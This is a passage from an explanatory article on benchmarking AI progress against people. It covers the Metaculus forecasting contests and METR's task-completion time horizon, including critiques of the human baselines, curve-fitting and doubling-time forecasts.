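The questions had also changed. The first two seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and Metaculus then added multiple-choice and numeric ones. The bots did worse on these, scoring −23.2 on numeric questions and −32.9 on multiple-choice ones in the fourth season, compared with −14.8 on yes-or-no questions. On yes-or-no questions alone, their score fell by about 6 points since the end of 2024 instead of 11, so the new types account for nearly half of the drop.

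The Pros were probably also stronger opponents than before. They had practised as a team for a year and had better AI tools for research. The Pros Metaculus asked thought that teamwork and borrowing each other's methods had helped more than the tools. The only evidence of how much they improved is their own account, since nobody gave them the old questions again.

The best evidence that bots were improving is the falling rank of a simple GPT-4o bot that Metaculus entered every season, almost unchanged. It finished 4th of 55, then 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. If its ability was constant, most of the field had overtaken it. Metaculus warns that ranks depend on who joins and leaves, and that the bot's prompt, news source and underlying model all changed slightly. The model's knowledge was also getting older, which would have hurt it even if the other bots had not improved. A similar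 bot built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell much less steadily, from 13th to 42nd, 34th and 54th. Still, the bots' apparent lack of progress against the Pros looks more like the result of both groups improving, on harder types of question, than a pause in AI progress.

The recovery in 2026 was nearly 19 points, with a standard error of about 5, which is much too large to be noise. A change in the mix of question types doesn't explain it either. According to Metaculus, the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions in spring, −5.0 on multiple choice and +3.5 on numeric ones. With the mix from mid-2025, their spring total would have been about −1.6 instead of −1.3. The Pros also had more time for each question in spring, three days instead of two. Metaculus held no contest against Pros in the second half of 2025, so we can't tell whether the bots caught up suddenly or gradually.

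The newest results, published on 1 December, are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The Pros' lead of 0.26 points is far from significant, but four of the ten individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring. The choice of bots matters as much as the choice of people. The ten best bots were level with the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, about as low as the best bots' score in 2024.

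In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions. Both contests provide good evidence that they equal top humans, but weaker evidence that they beat them. He adds that it is unclear how well this performance carries over to conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

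### The gap and the pace

A head-to-head score measures the bots' skill minus the Pros' skill, so a change in the score equals the bots' gain minus the Pros' gain. From mid-2025 to spring 2026, the bots gained 19 points on the Pros. If the Pros' skill didn't change over that time, the bots improved by 19 points. If the Pros improved by 5 points, the bots improved by 24, and if the Pros got 5 points worse, the bots improved by 14. The results fit all three cases equally well. Adding more questions would make the estimate of the difference more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two gains.

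Measuring the pace of AI progress requires a fixed reference, such as a set of old human forecasts, as on ForecastBench, or an unchanged bot that enters every season. Good Judgment is right that people's forecasts from 2024 are a poor guide to whether AI matches people in 2026, but their age is an advantage when measuring how fast the models improve. ForecastBench's rate of 0.016 a year is the slope of the models' line, and changing the superforecasters' score would move the parity date without affecting that slope. The slope does depend on the chain of shared questions and on the choice of scale.

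### When the people use AI

The human baseline will become harder to define in both contests. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks ranging from writing questions to writing reports, though always with people involved. If superforecasters do better in the new ForecastBench round than they did in 2024, some of the improvement may come from using the models they are competing against.

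An improving baseline also delays parity. If the gap is $g$, the models improve by $r_A$ a year and the people by $r_H$, the gap closes in

$$T = \frac{g}{r_A - r_H} \text{ years}.$$

If the gap is 0.020 and the models improve by 0.016 a year, as the October figures suggest, they will reach parity in 15 months, provided people don't improve. If AI tools make people better by 0.008 a year, parity will take two and a half years, and at 0.012 a year it will take five. If people improve as fast as the models, the models will never reach parity, even though they are improving as quickly as before.

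People who can see the AI's forecast could copy it and tie. Any lead they have over the AI then measures what their judgement adds to its forecast, which may be very little even if both are excellent. They could also do worse than the AI by overruling it when it was right. A client deciding whether to pay for people as well as software needs to compare people using the AI with the same AI alone. This comparison can't replace a baseline of people working without AI, and neither contest currently reports results separately for people with and without AI.

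## METR's time horizon: measuring AI by how long people take

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, times people on software tasks. It uses the times to measure how hard each task is, whereas a parity date needs a human score for the models to reach. An AI system's score is its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

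Kwa, West and colleagues proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmarks were saturating so fast that no single one could compare the language models GPT-2 (2019) and Claude 3.7 (2025). They also noted that benchmark builders tend to pick tasks that are hard for current models, which biases any comparison with people.

### From stopwatch to horizon

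Since January 2026, METR has used version 1.1 of its task suite, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take people a few seconds, and the longest take more than a day of work. Each comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people METR times on its tasks. They are contractors with about five years' relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. Typically, about four people try each task. METR discards the failed attempts and combines the successful times with a geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of $n$ times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary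 average is 2 hours 20 minutes. A geometric mean makes sense for times because a person who takes twice as long as usual exactly offsets one who takes half as long.

The AI then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ is higher for more capable systems, and $\beta$ is the drop in the log-odds each time the task gets twice as long. This is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is

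$$h = 2^{\alpha/\beta}.$$

Take a system with $\alpha = 4.14$ and $\beta = 0.6$. Its horizon is $2^{6.9}$ minutes, or about two hours. It succeeds on 35% of four-hour tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks and 77% of half-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon on the same curve is about 24 minutes.

METR's time horizon uses human working time as a unit rather than a score to beat, much as horsepower uses horses to measure engines. No point on the scale means "human level", so the chart doesn't flatten when models overtake the contractors METR timed. The measure is still relative, because timing different people would change the result even if the AI stayed the same.

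AI systems usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works alone for two hours. The AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

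### A doubling every few months

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger task suite. Using the old estimates for the earliest models, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was much shorter for recent models.

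| Tasks and models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Researchers disagree about whether progress really sped up in 2024 or the tests made it look that way.

METR kept adding models to the public chart until 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had too few hard tasks left, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called it nearly saturated a month after the expansion.

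METR resumed its measurements on 20 November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and gives the doubling time as 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The one-week figure therefore applies to tasks whose results are easy to check.

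A week is longer than most people at METR would have guessed a year ago, if one staff member's forecast is typical. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March she thought this much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or a little over six months at the latest pace, which fits a model released about seven months after Opus 4.6.

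Kwa and colleagues had extended the long-run trend and projected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Reaching that from 40 hours takes about two doublings. The horizon would get there in early 2028 if it continues to double every seven months, or in the middle of 2027 if it continues to double every 3.6 months.

### Slow contractors and long tasks

If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, the recorded time for every task would be twice what it should be. So would every model's horizon, from GPT-2's to GPT-6 Astra's. The ratio between any two horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move up by one doubling.

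A forecast changes slightly, because the true horizon reaches any given length one doubling later than the chart implies. In general, if the recorded times are too long by a factor $k$ and horizons double every $D$ months, the date slips by

$$D \times \log_2 k \text{ months}.$$

Even if the contractors took ten times as long as the right people would, a forecast would be off by only 3.3 doublings, or a year at the latest pace. A tenfold error in a human score would invalidate most of the comparisons in the previous sections.

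The doubling time is less safe if the error depends on the length of the task. Imagine that the best horizon truly doubles every six months, that METR's times are right for tasks of up to two hours, and that it increasingly overestimates longer ones, by 41% at four hours and 100% at eight. If each horizon shifts along with the tasks around it, the two kinds of error look like this:

| Month | True horizon | Every time doubled | Only tasks over 2 hours overestimated |
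|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 min | 1 h | 30 min |
| 6 | 1 h | 2 h | 1 h |
| 12 | 2 h | 4 h | 2 h |
| 18 | 4 h | 8 h | 5.7 h |
| 24 | 8 h | 16 h | 16 h |

In the last column, the doubling time falls from six months to four when the models reach the longer tasks, even though nothing about the models has changed. If METR instead underestimated how long people take on the longer tasks, a real acceleration could look like steady growth.

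METR has the fewest measurements for long tasks. It had successful human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa, the first author of the original paper, argues that even an error that grows with task length can't affect the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. This holds if the error builds up gradually. For example, if recorded times are right at one minute and double the true time at 16 hours, with the error growing evenly in between, a true doubling time of seven months would appear as 6.4 months. But Kwa also passes on a colleague's warning that a systematic error in the long tasks alone could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

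A change in the tasks has already made the trend steeper. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change in doubling time is within the statistical error of the first estimate, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so one would expect their results to agree fairly closely.

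The most thorough check of the human times is recent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, carried the uncertainty in each task's time through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons moved a good deal more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one contractor and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking account of failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. METR's practice of discarding failures makes tasks look shorter, since somebody who gives up after five hours has shown that the task takes at least that person more than five. (Kwa's defence is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.)

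The public data are not enough to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the results. If it did, these people's faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The newest models' horizons would then be too low relative to those of older models, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

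### Two minutes to make coffee

Kwa's note lists further limits that affect a horizon's length more than its growth. Top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the human times by about 25%. The contractors also start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or freelancer would, so someone who knows it might finish a "two-hour task" in far less time.

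The statistical uncertainty is large too. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Cotra gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The Opus 4.5 estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes with the new suite and later stood at 4 hours 53 minutes. In between, METR fixed a modelling mistake, and PulseAugur's *METR clarifies AI time horizon metric, highlighting modeling assumptions and limitations* reports that the fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, since a batch of unusually easy tasks helps every model, but Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

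Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to benchmarks with less detailed data, including ones for self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for computer tasks that require looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models' visual abilities were poor. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on these tasks. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

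METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, so one can convert the gap into time. A factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years at seven months per doubling. That is a long delay for anyone forecasting when AI could do an office job, but the gap would not change the slope of the trend.

For some work, human time doesn't predict AI success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price was unrelated to a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why it didn't predict success. When success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, the fitted curve is flat, and the length at which it crosses 50% means very little.

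### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A milder form of the same problem occurs inside METR's own suite. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from five hours to ten. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's public data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

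They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend but, in this case, never turns downwards:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t).$$

The function $f$ converts human time to difficulty for AI and is the same for all 26 systems. If METR's assumption held, $f$ would be straight. It is straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two or three minutes.

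So a jump in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on METR's chart. To put rough numbers on it, suppose each doubling of length adds one unit of difficulty on the straight parts of the curve and a fifth of a unit on the flat part. Tenfold is 3.3 doublings, so the first jump takes about 0.7 units of improvement and the second 3.3. Models that improve by one unit every six months would make the first jump in four months and the second in twenty. (The one-fifth is only for illustration.)

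Horizons in the flat part are also hard to estimate precisely. With the $\beta$ of 0.6 from the earlier example, a system needs about 15 percentage points more success to double its horizon on the straight parts, but only 3 on the flat part. A few lucky runs could have doubled the apparent horizon of a GPT-4-era model. For some of these models, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

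A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line does, so they checked theirs on data it had not seen. They divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a model fitted to the other four. They tested two versions of their method, the simpler of which is the formula above. The other also lets a task be harder or easier than its length suggests, lets tasks in the same family resemble each other, and accounts for repeated attempts tending to agree. (In 83% of cases, an AI's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the 60% expected if attempts were independent.) Both versions scored better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the three methods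 give nearly the same results, so the flat stretch gives little reason to doubt the latest measurements.

Nguyen and Fithian took METR's human times as given. Errors in those times would make task length a worse predictor of difficulty and could flatten part of the curve. We therefore can't tell how much of the flat stretch comes from the tasks and how much from errors in the times.

Besides horizons, their model estimates an ability for each AI system, the $\alpha$ in the formula, which they call its Rasch ability. It is in log-odds, like a W score before rescaling, and doesn't involve minutes. Their oddest finding is that when they stretched and shifted these abilities to fit the logarithmic axis of METR's original chart, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons ($R^2$ = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their own horizons were visibly further from METR's, even though these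 ought to be the better estimates of the same quantity.

The conversion from ability to time explains this. METR divides ability by the slope and treats the result as the logarithm of a time. Nguyen and Fithian do the same, but then use their bent curve to find the human time that corresponds to that difficulty. METR omits this last step, so the logarithm of its time horizon stays proportional to ability, and its plots in effect show Rasch ability on an axis labeled in minutes. That ability depends on a system's results on every task, not just those near its horizon.

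That is reassuring for anyone who uses the chart to judge the pace of progress, because equal steps in Rasch ability are equal steps in the log-odds of success, but it is less reassuring for anyone who wants to know how long a task GPT-4 could do. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the match might not hold for longer tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond a day of human work, and checks of a straight-line model will not reveal a bend.

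### Exponential in minutes, steady in points

If METR's logarithmic axis is a scale of ability, then ability has been rising roughly linearly, and the growth looks explosive only when we convert ability to minutes. Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, reached a similar conclusion from simpler numbers.

Lewis compared each model's horizon with its raw score, the percentage of METR's tasks that it completed. About every six points of score went with a doubling of the horizon:

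$$h \approx h_0 \times 2^{S/6},$$

where $S$ is the raw score in percentage points and $h_0$ is a constant. A model that goes from 50% to 56% doubles its horizon, and one that reaches 62% quadruples it. Steady gains in score thus become exponential growth in minutes.

The six points follow from how METR spread its tasks by length. The range from one second to 16 hours spans nearly 16 doublings. With tasks spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling contains about 6% of them, so a model that masters the tasks in the next doubling gains six points as its time horizon doubles.

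This alone doesn't count against the horizon. If METR had instead used 16 tasks that took 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 16 hours, a model whose horizon went from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 would have scored roughly 6%, 13%, 25%, 50% and 100%, with the raw score also doubling each time. The horizon is more robust than the raw score because it doesn't depend on how many tasks of each length the testers included.

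More fundamentally, Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, and that a more able person takes a constant fraction of the time a less able one does, whatever the task. Research on how long people take to answer test questions is broadly consistent with this. He also cites METR's finding that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on jobs from METR's code. If he is right, even modest and steady improvements in skill will multiply the length of task that a person or a program can handle. We don't usually describe schooling as an explosion in ability, yet a child's time horizon would grow by many orders of magnitude between learning times tables and finishing a doctorate in mathematics.

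Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support for this in *BRIDGE*. They estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks only from which AI systems solved them, using an IRT model in which tasks also differ in discrimination. Each further unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time, and a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time had an $R^2$ of 0.81. They then estimated horizons on other benchmarks without timing anyone and found a doubling time of about six months. They call this independent validation of METR's trend, but only the AI results are independent, because they used METR's human times to convert difficulty to minutes. A straight line can also fit well over such a wide range even if the relationship is flat in the middle.

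Lewis shows why minutes should not be treated as units of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has one of 719 minutes. If every added minute represented the same gain in capability, that 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The logarithmic scale seems to describe a good update far more sensibly, as a gain of 1.3 doublings. Kwa estimates GPT-2's horizon at between half a second and three seconds, so the models from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 had covered 12 to 15 doublings, and Opus 4.6 added about a tenth as much again.

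The intervals on both horizons are wide, and at the bottom of its range Opus 4.6 would be only 25 minutes ahead of the 293. But the oddity doesn't depend on these two models. Doubling any quantity adds as much as all the growth before it, so on a linear reading every model that doubles the horizon adds as much capability as all the progress before it. We can avoid this by treating equal ratios of time, rather than equal numbers of minutes, as equal gains in capability, a reading METR's logarithmic chart already encourages. The length of task that AI can do still grows exponentially on that reading, but this no longer supports the claim that capability itself does.

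### Paying by the hour

Lewis takes seriously the reply that minutes matter because employers pay for them. If a ten-hour task costs twice as much in labour as a five-hour one, an AI that can do the longer task is worth twice as much, however little extra ability it needed. The linear reading would then be right for economic value, even if it is wrong for skill.

Consider a firm that hands jobs to an AI. A person spends a fifth of each job's normal length checking the result, and redoes the whole job if the AI has failed. Ignoring the cost of running the AI, the average saving is

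$$\text{saving} = (p - 0.2) \times t,$$

where $p$ is the AI's chance of success and $t$ is how long the job takes a person. At the 50% horizon the firm saves 30% of the time. That is an hour and a half on a five-hour job and three hours on a ten-hour one, so doubling the horizon doubles the saving, as the reply requires.

But this assumes the firm has ten-hour jobs to do. If all its jobs take one hour, a longer horizon helps only by making success on those jobs more likely. The results below use the same $\beta$ as before.

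| AI's horizon | Chance of success on a one-hour job | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h | 50% | 30% |
| 2 h | 65% | 45% |
| 4 h | 77% | 57% |
| 8 h | 86% | 66% |

The first doubling raises the saving by half and the third by about a sixth. The firm can't save more than 80%, however long the horizon grows, because someone still has to check the work. If checking took half as long as the job, an AI would save nothing on jobs at its 50% horizon, no matter how long that horizon was. Kwa similarly points out that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, since an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

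Evidence from actual work also counts against the reply. The SWE-Lancer result does so because a job's price is a direct measure of its economic value. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Lewis points out that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, the effect of AI on software engineers in METR's studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. That is an improvement, but much less than a fivefold one.

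*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on research work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the horizons Naam infers from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The inferred horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements, and a constant gap of that size would be no worse than the one between software and screen work. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated one. If that continues, the doubling time on METR's tasks will overstate how fast AI is taking over paid work, even if the human times are perfectly accurate.

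## Time horizons compared with human reliability, and forecasts of an infinite horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task on which an AI succeeds half the time. It doesn't account for people's own failures, which are more common on longer tasks. In early 2026, the LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposed defining the horizon as the length of the longest task on which an AI is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. With this definition, the same test results give a doubling time of 1.9 months instead of 6.8, and a forecast that horizons will become infinite in 2026 or 2027.

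Some forecasters argue, for a different reason, that the ordinary 50% horizon must also become infinite eventually. Their best-known model represents this argument with a single number, and changing that number can move the forecast date by two decades.

### How often people succeed

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports how often people failed as well as how long they took. METR's own staff succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks of under a minute, and its contractors succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer tasks. An appendix gives about 460 attempts for the same 286 successes, which would make the contractors' success rate 62%. On many of the longest tasks, more people failed than succeeded.

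METR fitted the same kind of curve to these human results as to an AI's, and the people's 50% horizon was about an hour and a half. One would expect about eight hours, since METR paid contractors for up to that long on a task. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 was already longer than the people's, at 110 minutes.

METR thinks the human figure of an hour and a half is artificially low. It needed successful attempts, since only those gave it a usable time, and its payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early so they could move on to a task with better expected earnings. Some people lacked the expertise for a particular task, and others stopped for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. These are good reasons to distrust the figure, but we can't infer from them how well-paid, determined people would have done.

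The LessWrong author accepts that the human data are weak but argues that a fixed 50% threshold is worse because it isn't based on human performance. Extending the human curve suggests that people would succeed on only about 3% of month-long tasks if a month is 720 hours, or about 7% if it is METR's working month of 167 hours. Requiring an AI to succeed on 50% of such tasks before calling it human-level would then set a much higher standard than people meet.

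### Where the two curves cross

In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as tasks get longer. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the AI, and $\alpha_h$ and $\beta_h$ describe people, the two are equally reliable at the length $t$ where

$$\alpha - \beta \log_2 t = \alpha_h - \beta_h \log_2 t.$$

Solving for $t$ gives the human-reliability horizon:

$$H = 2^{(\alpha - \alpha_h)/(\beta - \beta_h)}.$$

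With $t$ in minutes, $\alpha$ is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task and $\beta$ is the drop in log-odds each time task length doubles. People have an $\alpha_h$ of 2.55 and a $\beta_h$ of about 0.39, while GPT-5 has 4.1 and 0.58. GPT-5's lead is therefore 1.55 on one-minute tasks and shrinks by 0.19 with each doubling. GPT-5 and people become equally likely to succeed after about eight doublings, at 269 minutes (about four and a half hours) with unrounded figures. This is longer than GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2.3 hours because both GPT-5 and people succeed only about 36% of the time on tasks of four and a half hours.

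If the two slopes get closer, the AI keeps its lead on longer tasks. Halving the difference between them doubles the number of doublings, which squares the horizon in minutes, so GPT-5's 269 minutes would become about 50 days. When the slopes are equal, the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite, so an AI that starts ahead stays ahead at every task length.

Steady progress can therefore look explosive. Suppose the AI's lead on one-minute tasks stays at 1.55, and the difference in slope between the AI and humans shrinks from 0.20 to zero in four equal yearly steps. The horizon then grows from 3.6 hours to 21 hours, 32 days, 4,000 years and finally infinity, although the AI's slope improves by the same amount each year. The 1.9-month doubling time fairly describes how fast AI was overtaking METR's participants on longer and longer tasks, but it isn't evidence that AI was improving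 three or four times as fast as METR had thought.

### 444 billion minutes

The author had almost finished when METR published its results for Claude Opus 4.5. Until then, the highest human-reliability horizon had been 440 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Claude's slope was 0.40, barely steeper than the human slope, and its horizon was calculated as 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

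The author warns against taking that number literally. According to the fitted curves, both Claude and METR's participants would succeed at tasks of that length only a few times in a million. A more modest reading is that Claude was, on average, more reliable than METR's participants at every task length in the suite.

Even that depends on how good the participants were. According to their curve, they succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. The author recalculated Claude's horizon for hypothetical people who succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks and do as well as the participants on one-minute tasks. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

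| Human success on 16-hour tasks | Human-reliability horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's participants) | 444 billion minutes |
| 25% | about 3 years |
| 30% | about 80 hours |
| 50% | 35.9 minutes |
| 80% | about 6 minutes |

If people did only eight percentage points better on the longest tasks, the horizon of 840,000 years would shrink to 80 hours. The human baseline can also change how models rank. Compared with METR's participants, Claude has a horizon a billion times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but compared with the people in the 50% row, Claude's is slightly shorter, at 35.9 minutes against 39.4 minutes. An error in human success rates affects each model differently, whereas the error in human times described in the previous section changed every model's horizon by the same factor.

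A commenter on *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* raised the further problem that Claude's long horizon may come more from failures on fairly short tasks than from success on long ones. A model that fails more of the easy tasks has a flatter curve, which pushes this measure towards infinity. Imagine a second model with Claude's 50% horizon of 289 minutes and GPT-5's steeper slope. It would succeed on 94% of ten-minute tasks and 27% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 88% and 33% for Claude. Most users would find it hard to choose between the two, yet the second model's human-reliability horizon would be 41 hours.

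In METR's note on the limits of its method, Thomas Kwa described a related weakness. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, and a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. He would prefer a more flexible curve, but METR had too few tasks to fit one well.

### Dates for overtaking people at every length

An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the author also fitted a hyperbola,

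$$H = \frac{A}{(t_c - t)^m},$$

where $t$ is now the date and $t_c$ is the date on which the horizon becomes infinite. $A$ and $m$ set the height and steepness of the curve. The fit used only models released before Claude Opus 4.5.

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | AI more reliable than people at every length |
|---|---|
| 22% (METR's participants) | 2 September 2026 |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 |
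| 80% | 16 April 2027 |

These dates are much closer together than Claude's horizons in the earlier table because the curve is nearly vertical, so even a huge change in the horizon corresponds to a small change in the date. This makes the forecast look robust, but that robustness depends on the trend being a hyperbola.

The statistical evidence for a hyperbolic trend is thin. A standard comparison that penalises extra parameters gave the hyperbola a weight of 99%, against 1% for an exponential. But the author left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose results were questionable, and says that the outcome depends heavily on which models are included. Extending the trend in the slopes, instead of the horizons, puts the date of an infinite horizon around 2029. Those slopes are very noisy, and the commenter saw no consistent trend in them. All the dates assume that the human curve stays straight far beyond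 the longest tasks anyone attempted.

Claude Opus 4.5 practically met the first date more than eight months early. We can roughly check the other two using the horizon of about a working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November. If we extend the human curves to 40 hours, METR's participants would succeed 14% of the time, the people in the 50% row 42%, and those in the 80% row 77%. A model that succeeds half the time at that length is ahead of the first two groups and well behind the third. So the December date looks about right for week-long tasks, although METR measured the newer models partly on different tasks. To be ahead at every length, a model would also need a success rate that falls as slowly with task length as the human rate does. The April date is still open.

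These dates depend on which people the AI is compared with, as do forecasts of when AI will match humans at forecasting. METR could find out which row of the table is closest to the truth by paying people enough to keep trying for 16 hours.

### Must the 50% horizon become infinite?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that even METR's ordinary horizon will outgrow an exponential if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ever built. An AGI that can complete every task human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, has an infinite 50% horizon, because no task is too long for it. An exponential is finite on every date, so the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point before such a system arrived. An infinite horizon in this sense means only that the length of a task is no obstacle, not that the system's ability is unlimited.

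*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains how this might happen. The group points out that people don't learn a separate skill for twenty-year projects. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook one stage at a time, using ordinary skills such as programming and hiring, and what the group calls meta-skills (learning new skills, combining them and working out which one to use). An AI that acquires the meta-skills could handle projects of any length. The group therefore expects that going from a horizon of one second to one day takes more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, though the two ratios are about the same.

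There is some evidence that AI systems were acquiring at least one such skill. METR examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. In 12 of the GPT-4 failures, the model kept repeating an action that had already failed. o1 did this in only two of its failures, while half of its failures came from abandoning the task too early.

The argument is weakest on what it means for people to be able to do a task. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who succeeded. This works for a two-hour task that most competent programmers finish, but much less well for the hardest tasks. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, after generations of mathematicians had failed. By METR's rule, proving it is a seven-year task that humans can do. An AI that failed at half of such tasks would have a finite horizon, yet it would be far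 more reliable than nearly every mathematician who ever tried one.

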